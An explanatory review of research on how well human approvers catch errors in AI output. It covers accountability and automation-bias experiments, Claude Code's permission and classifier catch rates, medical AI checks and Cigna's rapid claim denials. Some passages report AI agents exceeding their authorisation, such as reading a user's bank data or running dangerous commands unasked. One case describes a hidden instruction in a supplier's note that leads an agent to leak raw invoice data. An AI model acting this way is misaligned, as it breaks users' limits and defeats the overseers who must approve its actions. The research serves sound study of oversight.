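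*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that mostly favour process accountability over outcome accountability. People who expected to explain their reasoning searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing investment. Patil and colleagues suggest this is because people who answer only for results may become so anxious that their thinking gets rigid, and because they learn that they must be accurate but not how to be.

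Holding people accountable sometimes makes their judgment worse or has no effect on it. In one experiment that Patil and colleagues describe, accountability for outcomes hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks where people had to take in a whole pattern at once. In another, people held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to use a scoring rule they had been given, because they tried to find something better. An approver who does the same with a good AI system will reject correct work. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen found that having to justify how they made a judgment changed neither people's accuracy nor the strategies they used (*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*).

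Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory advantage would survive in a real organisation. Participants in these experiments usually don't know which procedures the evaluator considers good, so they have to think about what they could defend. Employees usually know from a policy or checklist, so process accountability can encourage them to follow an accepted procedure even if it is a bad one. An approver who must tick "I have reviewed this output" can comply in a second.

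Some of the benefit credited to process accountability could also come from being treated with respect. Participants held accountable for their process generally expected an interview about how they had decided, which could make them feel that the researchers valued their views. Several of the experiments on outcome accountability, by contrast, offered only a bonus for good results.

### Experiments with automated aids

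The question for AI sign-off is whether accountability reduces automation bias, and the first results suggested that it does. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested two groups of people in a simulated cockpit (*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, 1996). Those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias.

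*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a further report, published in 2000 by three of the same researchers. Participants in computerised flight trials who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) notes in its summary of the work that the benefit came from accountability for overall performance or for the accuracy of decisions. This matters for approvers because their managers may judge them partly or mainly on how quickly they clear a queue.

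In a related experiment with pilots trained on computerised cockpits, holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But when the researchers analysed the data afterwards, they found that some pilots felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation, regardless of what they had been told. These pilots double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

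Pilots' sense of responsibility wasn't assigned at random, so the result doesn't establish that feeling responsible makes people check more when an imposed duty doesn't. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots who had checked carefully may instead have been happier to describe themselves as accountable. The result could help an airline choose pilots, but it doesn't show that an employer can produce the same care by telling people that they are responsible.

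The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming information that had not been there. Asking approvers about their checks later is therefore an unreliable way to hold them to account, because they can sincerely describe a check that never took place.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, as one would expect if they were following its advice, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Accountability seems to have helped most when the aid gave more bad recommendations. However, an aid that is wrong 40% of the time constantly reminds people to check, and most organisations would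 not use one.

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports that the experimenter was in the room in nearly all of this research. Most approvers work without anyone watching. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer simulation alongside an automated partner, with no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in the player's and partner's separate scores, but not significantly in the combined score or in how prepared they felt to justify their actions. So the prospect of an interview can change behaviour when nobody is watching, though the comparison favoured finding an effect because the other group had been told that their play wasn't being recorded.

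### A warning against a duty

Kupfer and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles an office approval. They asked 93 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine working in human resources. Each chose five of ten applicants for a job with the help of a dashboard that appeared to use AI, then did the same for a second job. The researchers planted three errors for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

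One group received basic instructions. A second was also warned that similar systems had made errors and told that it was essential to check all relevant information. The third was told that EU data protection law gave people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. Its members were told that they therefore had to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning.

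| Average per person | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed applicant pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on chatbot transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

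The warning increased checking on four of the eighteen measures. The responsibility instruction had no significant effect on any of them, and neither instruction led to significantly better choices.

The warning didn't help people choose better applicants, even though those who checked more tended to do so. The task was fairly easy, and every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. For the second job, the warned group also spent some of its extra effort on transcripts of a chatbot's conversations with applicants about their personalities, where none of the planted errors could be found.

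Responsibility could have had as large an effect as the warning without the experiment detecting it. With about 30 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of responsibility runs from about four fewer detailed pages to eight more, and the warning added about seven. Another suggestion is that even the comparison group felt somewhat accountable, because everyone in an experiment expects the researchers to judge them. I find this more convincing than Kupfer and colleagues' suggestion that people do better when they answer for the process than for the outcome, because the group held responsible expected to answer questions about their reasoning, which sounds like process accountability.

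Some evidence suggests that people can feel responsible without checking more. When asked afterwards whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, the third group agreed more than the others, scoring 3.5 out of 5 against 2.6 for those with basic instructions, but their recorded clicks did not differ significantly. In Skitka's flight experiment, students with an aid missed far more unannounced events than those without one, yet rated their own effort just as highly. Reminding people that checking is their duty won't help much if they can't tell that their checking has slipped.

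### Does the act of signing make people careful?

Participants in the studies so far were told that they were accountable, but a sign-off also involves a physical or electronic act. The US audit regulator once argued that signing had its own psychological effect, and for several years a famous experiment seemed to support a similar idea.

*Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) proposed that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty before filling in a form rather than after. In one laboratory experiment, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and were paid accordingly. Of those who signed at the top of the form, 37% claimed more than they had earned, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a field experiment with a car insurer, customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles,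 which would raise their premiums. Government agencies began to move the signature line on their forms.

In 2020 Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, whose team included all five original researchers, reported that they could not reproduce the effect. They repeated the laboratory experiment with 1,235 people and ran five variations on it with another 4,559. Signing first made no difference to honesty. The next year three researchers who write the blog *Data Colada* showed that somebody had fabricated data in the insurance experiment. Among other anomalies, the miles that customers supposedly drove were spread evenly between zero and 50,000, whereas real drivers cluster around typical distances. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021. In 2023 the same bloggers reported signs of tampering in the laboratory experiment too.

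The collapse of this finding removes a popular argument for making people sign, but it doesn't prove that signatures are useless. The experiments mainly compared signing early with signing late, on forms that asked people for facts they already knew. An approver has to find errors they don't already know about. Someone who misses a wrong figure in an AI-written summary can sign honestly anywhere on the page because they believe the summary is right, so making them more honest would not reveal the error.

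### Choosing what is easiest to defend

People who expect to explain a decision may look for the option that is easiest to explain, which is sometimes different from the one most likely to be right. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found signs of this among staff from several advertising agencies who took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could make them favour information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, and didn't always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information.

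For someone approving AI output, the most defensible choice may be to agree with the system. In an invented example, an approver must either accept an AI's answer or replace it with the only alternative, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is wrong. Overruling it is therefore more likely to give the correct answer. But wrongly overruling the AI would bring the approver ten units of blame, while wrongly following it would bring only three, because "the system recommended it" is a respectable excuse. The expected blame is 4 units for overruling (40% of ten) and 1.8 for following (60% of three). To minimise blame, the approver should overrule the AI only when the chance that it is wrong is above 77%. Raising both penalties by the same proportion would not change that threshold.

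The incentive reverses if the organisation punishes people more for wrongly trusting a machine than for wrongly overruling it. An approver will then reject good work to avoid blame. In either case, approvers try to avoid the mistake that looks worse to the person holding them accountable.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, tested how the prospect of outside scrutiny affects reliance on an algorithm. They asked 410 people, recruited online, to estimate the value of a house as if they owned it. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it on an application for a business loan, where a lender would presumably examine it. Each person then received a second estimate, always 6% lower than their own, from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and could revise their figure.

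The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it fully. When participants had no information about the algorithm's accuracy, those reporting to a lender moved 0.72 of the way, and those deciding for themselves moved 0.53. For someone who first valued the house at $300,000, the algorithm would have suggested $282,000. Moving 0.72 of the way would give a final figure of about $287,000, and moving 0.53 of the way would give about $290,500.

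People who are held accountable don't always prefer an algorithm. When participants learned that 90% of the advisor's estimates were accurate, those reporting to a lender gave the algorithm about the same weight as before, 0.70, but the weight they gave the human agent rose from 0.58 to 0.79. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10% of estimates that were inaccurate, and forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's.

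The researchers suspected that people lean on the algorithm because it looks objective, which is useful to someone who must defend a number. In a follow-up with 101 people, 54% of those who had to give an objective estimate chose the algorithm over the human agent, compared with 37% of those who had to give an accurate one. The statistical evidence for this difference was borderline.

The house experiment supports the idea of defensive reliance but doesn't quite prove it. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted the difference between 0.72 and 0.53. The people applying for a loan felt only slightly more pressure to justify themselves, scoring 3.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.4. The advice was always 6% below the person's first guess, whatever the house was really worth, so we can't tell whether following it made the estimates better or worse. Still, employers who assume that accountable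 approvers will be more sceptical of AI should take the result seriously, because the people under more pressure here relied on the advice more.

### Do the results apply when the stakes are real?

Participants in these experiments had almost nothing to lose. Many of Kupfer and colleagues' students took part for course credit, and the people valuing houses received one dollar for about seven minutes' work. A doctor or engineer who approves something dangerous could lose a licence, so they might well check more carefully than these participants did.

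Higher stakes may make people check more carefully, but they also strengthen the motive to choose the defensible answer. Hall (2015) lists wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations among the harms that researchers have linked to accountability. The evidence from people with more at stake isn't especially encouraging. Imposed accountability had no measurable effect on pilots, although they were only in a simulator, and naming American audit partners had little detectable effect on their work. The pilots and partners may already have felt so accountable that these measures could add little.

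Laboratory studies probably exaggerate the benefit in other ways. The sessions are short, and any interview comes straight afterwards. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. An employee who approves outputs every day for a year and never has to explain one has good reason to stop expecting questions.

Sluga defends laboratory experiments for a different reason. Researchers can try forms of accountability that organisations don't use yet, and if one works, an organisation could adopt it. On this view, the unfamiliar setting is partly an advantage. But someone would still have to test the new arrangement in a workplace.

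### What could reconcile the findings

Timing does not fully explain the disagreement, since Kupfer and colleagues told people about their responsibility before they started, as the theory recommends, and still found no effect. What people had to answer for probably matters more. In the flight experiments that found an effect, people answered for accuracy or overall performance on a task where the right response was clear. The students choosing applicants were told of a legal duty and a general responsibility for the decision, so they could reasonably have thought that a sensible explanation of their choice would be enough.

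Checking was also easier in the flight task than in the hiring task. In Skitka's version of the flight task, participants only had to look at the other instruments on the screen. In the hiring task, each applicant's details were on a separate page, one click away from the ranking, so a thorough check meant opening and reading ten pages. People who felt equally responsible might therefore have caught more errors in the flight task, though only an experiment that varied both responsibility and ease of checking could confirm this.

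Adding a second person doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight experiment in which two-person crews were just as prone to it as people working alone. One likely reason is that people who share a task each feel less responsible for it. Cummings suggests that people can also hand some of their responsibility to the computer, as if it were another member of the group. An approver who checks a colleague's AI-assisted work could easily assume that the colleague, the system or both have already dealt with the details.

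None of the aids in these experiments was a language model. The flight aids gave short prompts and the house-pricing algorithm gave a number, whereas a language model can also give a fluent explanation of its answer. This difference could matter, because someone who expects to justify an approval can repeat the explanation without checking whether it is true and still sound well prepared. Bluffing would be harder if they were asked what the original document says on a particular page.

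## How often do human approvers catch AI errors?

Experiments on accountability mostly compare one group of checkers with another, but an employer also needs to know how many of an AI system's errors a typical approver stops. Some of the most direct evidence concerns Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

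Neither figure measures how often people catch errors, and most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users can compare a plan with what they had in mind, and they may reject it just to ask for changes. The 97% also covers only requests that people still see. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

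### One dangerous command among the safe ones

Anthropic measured the catch rate in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a specially built test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

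The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a sampling margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

The experiment gives companies little reason to expect that a person will catch what an automated check misses. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those, about 5%. Counting a refusal by either the classifier or the testers as a catch would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

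The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how the experimenters chose when to make the swap, and the people who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Fatigue or habit probably still caused at least part of the drop.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. It published the experiment in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, which also claimed that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. A count of refusals leaves little room for interpretation, but Anthropic chose what to test and what to compare it with. The testers were not protecting their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they knew they were being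 evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

The announcement also omits the testers' false rejection rate. If they rejected safe commands about 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests, their approval multiplied the odds that a command was safe by only about 1.1.

Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious about the classifier. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous without the user's authorisation. The classifier missed 17% of them, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The article calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. The later announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

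Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because another AI model graded the harm. It still shows that dangerous actions get past human approvers in real use.

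### Higher catch rates in other tests of agents

People without a software background did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions: 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

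The catch rate depended heavily on what counted as an error. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Many of the 30 may have welcomed the phone call, so approving it was a mistake only by the researcher's definition. That explanation doesn't apply to Anthropic's testers, because the command in their test was clearly dangerous.

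Yan also tested a version in which an AI model screened the actions first. It let eight necessary actions through automatically and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unauthorised ones. The 44 people in this group blocked only 53.9% of the unauthorised actions. Screening reduced the number of decisions they had to make but did not make them better at spotting bad requests.

Approvers cannot catch some errors from the approval request alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so an approver who sees only this request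 cannot tell that it breaks the user's rule.

The researchers asked 80 volunteers to each make 12 decisions about requests like this, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, people stopped 45% of the unsafe actions and wrongly refused 8.3% of the safe ones. Other groups saw more background, and the group with the fullest and best-organised information stopped 75.8% of the unsafe actions but refused 14.2% of the safe ones. The median decision took 33 seconds in that group and 16 seconds with the conventional prompt.

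Both studies probably overstate how much approvers catch at work. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, half of the requests were unsafe, and in Yan's nearly two in five were unauthorised, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Judging requests was also their whole task, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to program and each request interrupted them.

In Skitka's flight simulation from the 1990s, students caught about 35% of the aid's errors, a rate between these extremes. They followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though they had reliable gauges to check. Only one student avoided all six errors.

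Reports from real users help explain how approvals fail, though they can't provide a catch rate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

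*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for errors that reviewers had missed at one company by checking whether engineers had to fix their code more often after a colleague had reviewed and accepted an AI-written change. The engineers submitted a fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than repairing more mistakes. This is mildly reassuring about the code that passes review, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers caught many errors or the AI made few.

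### Doctors reviewing AI advice

Expertise does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed that an AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

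| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is effectively a catch rate, since readers could rate these mammograms correctly only by departing from the AI's suggestion. The rate more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly. They could evidently read mammograms well, so the suggestion probably changed their reading.

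Training in AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a test, in the summer of 2025, of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

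These averages probably understate the effect of the flawed advice, because they include three patients for whom both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those patients, the adjusted gap of 14 points would be about 28 points on the cases with flawed advice. The doctors were also free to ignore the AI. About 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, so some never saw its errors.

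Clinicians reject a lot of AI work in everyday practice. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a 16-week Dutch trial in which 100 clinicians sent 919 messages for which the software had drafted a reply. They started from a blank page 42% of the time. When they started from the draft, most kept no more than a tenth of its text, so only about a quarter of all the messages contained more than that. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same pattern in other pilots, where use of the drafts was low and editing was almost universal.

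The Dutch trial did not establish which drafts were medically wrong, so the clinicians' changes are not evidence of a high catch rate. In one example, the draft told a patient to wait three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending in a stool sample. The clinician advised four weeks, explained what the next test might be and added some sympathy. The clinician may have been correcting an error, adding detail or writing in a more personal style. A doctor can also rewrite most of a message and still miss a wrong dose in the part left unchanged.

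### Checks that worked

Human checking removes most errors in some medical settings. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who has just dictated a note knows roughly what it should contain, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. The review warns that omissions are harder to find because the reader has to notice what is missing.

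*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found one invention and six omissions. The invented passage described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The omissions may not have mattered much, since doctors who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time. One invention is not enough to estimate a general catch rate, but a doctor can quickly check this kind of error against the patient's record.

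In a randomised trial, general cardiologists assessed complex cases with help from AMIE, a medical language model from Google. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (statements the model had made up) in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations and that cardiologists and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed. AMIE also corrected itself when they asked about a doubtful statement, which made it easy to follow up a suspicion.

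In all three cases, the checker had something to compare the output with, such as a memory of the dictation or a patient's record. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had the mammogram in front of them, but reading a mammogram takes judgement, which a suggested answer can influence. Looking up whether a patient received a splint leaves little room for that influence.

### When people spoil good work

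False rejections were the bigger problem in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. In this study, 373 people decided whether written accounts of car accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true, after seeing verdicts from what they believed was a lie-detection system. The researchers had simulated the system to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

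The researchers scored both the system and its users by area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating for truthfulness than a randomly chosen lie, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The accurate system scored 0.90 on its own, while the people using it scored 0.76. The first section misread these figures as percentages of correct answers, so its estimate that people overturned between 16% and 27% of the system's correct answers is invalid. The experiment does show that people made the accurate system's judgements substantially worse. With the inaccurate system, they scored 0.57 against its 0.54, which was not a significant improvement.

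When the accurate system called a statement a lie, people moved its rating an average of 17 points out of 100 towards the truthful end, compared with less than three points the other way when it called a statement true. They changed its lie verdicts even more when it was confident. This is partly because a rating already at one end of the scale can only move in one direction, but the same limit applies to confident verdicts of truth, and people did not make larger changes to those. The researchers suggest that people assume others are honest and dislike calling someone a liar. People who thought they were better than the system at spotting lies also changed its ratings more.

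In an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021), which the same paper describes, a model's accuracy at detecting lies fell from 69% to chance once people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

Doctors may have similarly ignored good advice from a language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases and let half the doctors use a model as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. But the doctors had to decide what to ask the model, so some of them may never have seen the good answers it could give.

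*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which students who used a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either unaided students or the model alone. To outperform the model, the students must have accepted much of its good advice while correcting or avoiding some of its mistakes. According to the paper, researchers have rarely demonstrated such a result.

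### Why a second opinion adds so little

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to measure how much people can add to a stronger AI. More than 420 members of the public and the language model GPT-5-mini answered questions that tested knowledge, reading of long documents and the detection of deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time.

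The model was wrong and the human answer right on just 8.9% of the questions. The model was wrong on about 31% overall, so even switching to the human answer at exactly the right times would have fixed fewer than three in ten of its errors. In practice, nobody knows when to switch. The researchers tried switching when the model's confidence was low, but its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. The best combination reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, which was too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

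For the questions on which the model was least confident, the researchers then showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This is closer to what an approver sees. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Seeing the model's answers raised human accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct answers, not catching incorrect ones. People also tended to choose the model's first suggestion even when its second was correct.

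The participants were members of the public answering questions that included graduate-level science, so a specialist would probably have caught more. They did slightly better than the model on one set of questions about hidden manipulation. They noticed social tricks, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. Xu and colleagues see some promise in such tasks, because a checker who makes different mistakes from the AI can add more than one who is only accurate.

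### Which failure matters more

Whether missed errors or false rejections are the bigger problem depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. The table below applies measured rates to 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. This assumes the rates stay the same when bad actions are this rare, which is optimistic about the human approvers.

| Check | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Bad actions passed | Good actions stopped |
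|---|---|---|---|---|
| People approving each action (Yan) | 59.6% | 5.9% | 40 | 584 |
| People with a conventional prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 45.0% | 8.3% | 55 | 825 |
| People with the fullest information (Hossain and colleagues) | 75.8% | 14.2% | 24 | 1,403 |
| First stage of the auto mode classifier (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 8.5% | 7 | 842 |
| Both stages of the classifier (Anthropic) | 83% | 0.4% | 17 | 40 |

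The three human checks produce far more false rejections (good actions stopped) than missed errors (bad actions let through). With either Yan's approvers or the conventional prompt, missed errors would outnumber false rejections only if more than about 13% of the actions were bad. But a false rejection may just mean that a programmer has to try again, while a single bad command can delete a company's data. Compared with the conventional prompt, giving approvers the fullest information would stop 31 more bad actions but also 578 more good ones. That is worthwhile if a bad action does at least 19 times as much harm as a false rejection, which is plausible for deleting data but much less so for sending a routine email.

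Anthropic faced the same choice when designing its classifier. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks those flags. The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions the first stage had caught. The company accepted those extra misses because constant false alarms would have made the tool tiresome to use.

When the approver replaces the AI's answer with another, as a doctor does with a suggested diagnosis, a false rejection introduces a new error. Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 90 cases out of 100, and the approver corrects five of the ten errors but also replaces nine of the right answers with wrong ones. The number of errors rises from ten to 14, even though the approver caught half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right in 99 cases out of 100, the approver has only one error to find, and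 replacing a single right answer with a wrong one cancels out the benefit of correcting it.

Employers are likely to notice when an approver lets an AI error through, but not when an approver rejects correct work. If a bad command takes down a website, somebody investigates. But the AI's version usually disappears when an approver replaces a correct diagnosis or discards a sound draft, and nobody checks later whether it was right.

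## What happens to checking when volume grows and errors become rare?

An approver who catches 60% of an AI system's errors this year may catch a much smaller share next year, even with the same skill and good intentions. As AI systems produce more work and make fewer mistakes, the approver has less time for each output, sees errors too rarely to expect them, and has less to gain from checking. These three pressures often occur together, but they have different causes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

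### Seconds per decision

Someone who has to approve 400 outputs in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. If the queue triples, that falls to 24 seconds. The best-informed group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment spent longer than that, a median of 33 seconds, on short requests from a software agent.

The best-documented case of rapid sign-off comes from the American health insurer Cigna. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In an investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica obtained internal records of a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checked each bill against a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepted for that test or treatment and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims,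 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, the 300,000 denials took doctors about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records. The executive who helped design the system agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and said manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

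Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a fuller reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said the system covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that most claims it reviewed were paid automatically, and that PxDx denials made up less than 1% of the company's claims. Cigna also said that the review denied nobody care because it took place after treatment, and that most patients owed nothing extra. On a later fact page, it added that doctors could resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code.

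The reply concerns how much harm the denials did and whether the software was AI, but it contains no different figure for the time doctors spent. Whether or not the software was AI, a doctor can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctor's signature could not have added assurance about that patient, though it could still have satisfied a rule that a doctor must decide.

Nobody knows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. ProPublica reported that Cigna rejected one patient's claim for a $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so the company would have heard little about its mistakes even if it had made many.

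Cigna's doctors had longer for other decisions, such as whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for each of these, according to a later ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. A former medical director recalled colleagues saying that they could not do the job well in that time.

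Research on patent offices gives better evidence that cutting review time lowers quality. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on review capacity, cites a study of examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they were allotted for each application. After promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners were presumably no less able than before, so the lost time is a likely cause. They erred towards approval, as one would expect if refusing an application takes more work than granting it.

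### Why people miss rare errors

Giving the approver more time may not be enough if almost every output is correct. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In the first such experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

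The usual explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they want more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated this evidence threshold, called the criterion, from sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from everything else. Rarity made people demand much more evidence but had no reliable effect on sensitivity.

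A stricter criterion for rejecting outputs lets more errors through but rejects less good work, as an invented example shows. Suppose an approver judges how suspicious each output looks. Correct outputs score 0 on average and wrong ones 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An approver who rejects everything above 1 misses 16% of the errors and rejects 16% of the good work. Raising the threshold to 2 increases the misses to 50% and reduces the false rejections to about 2%.

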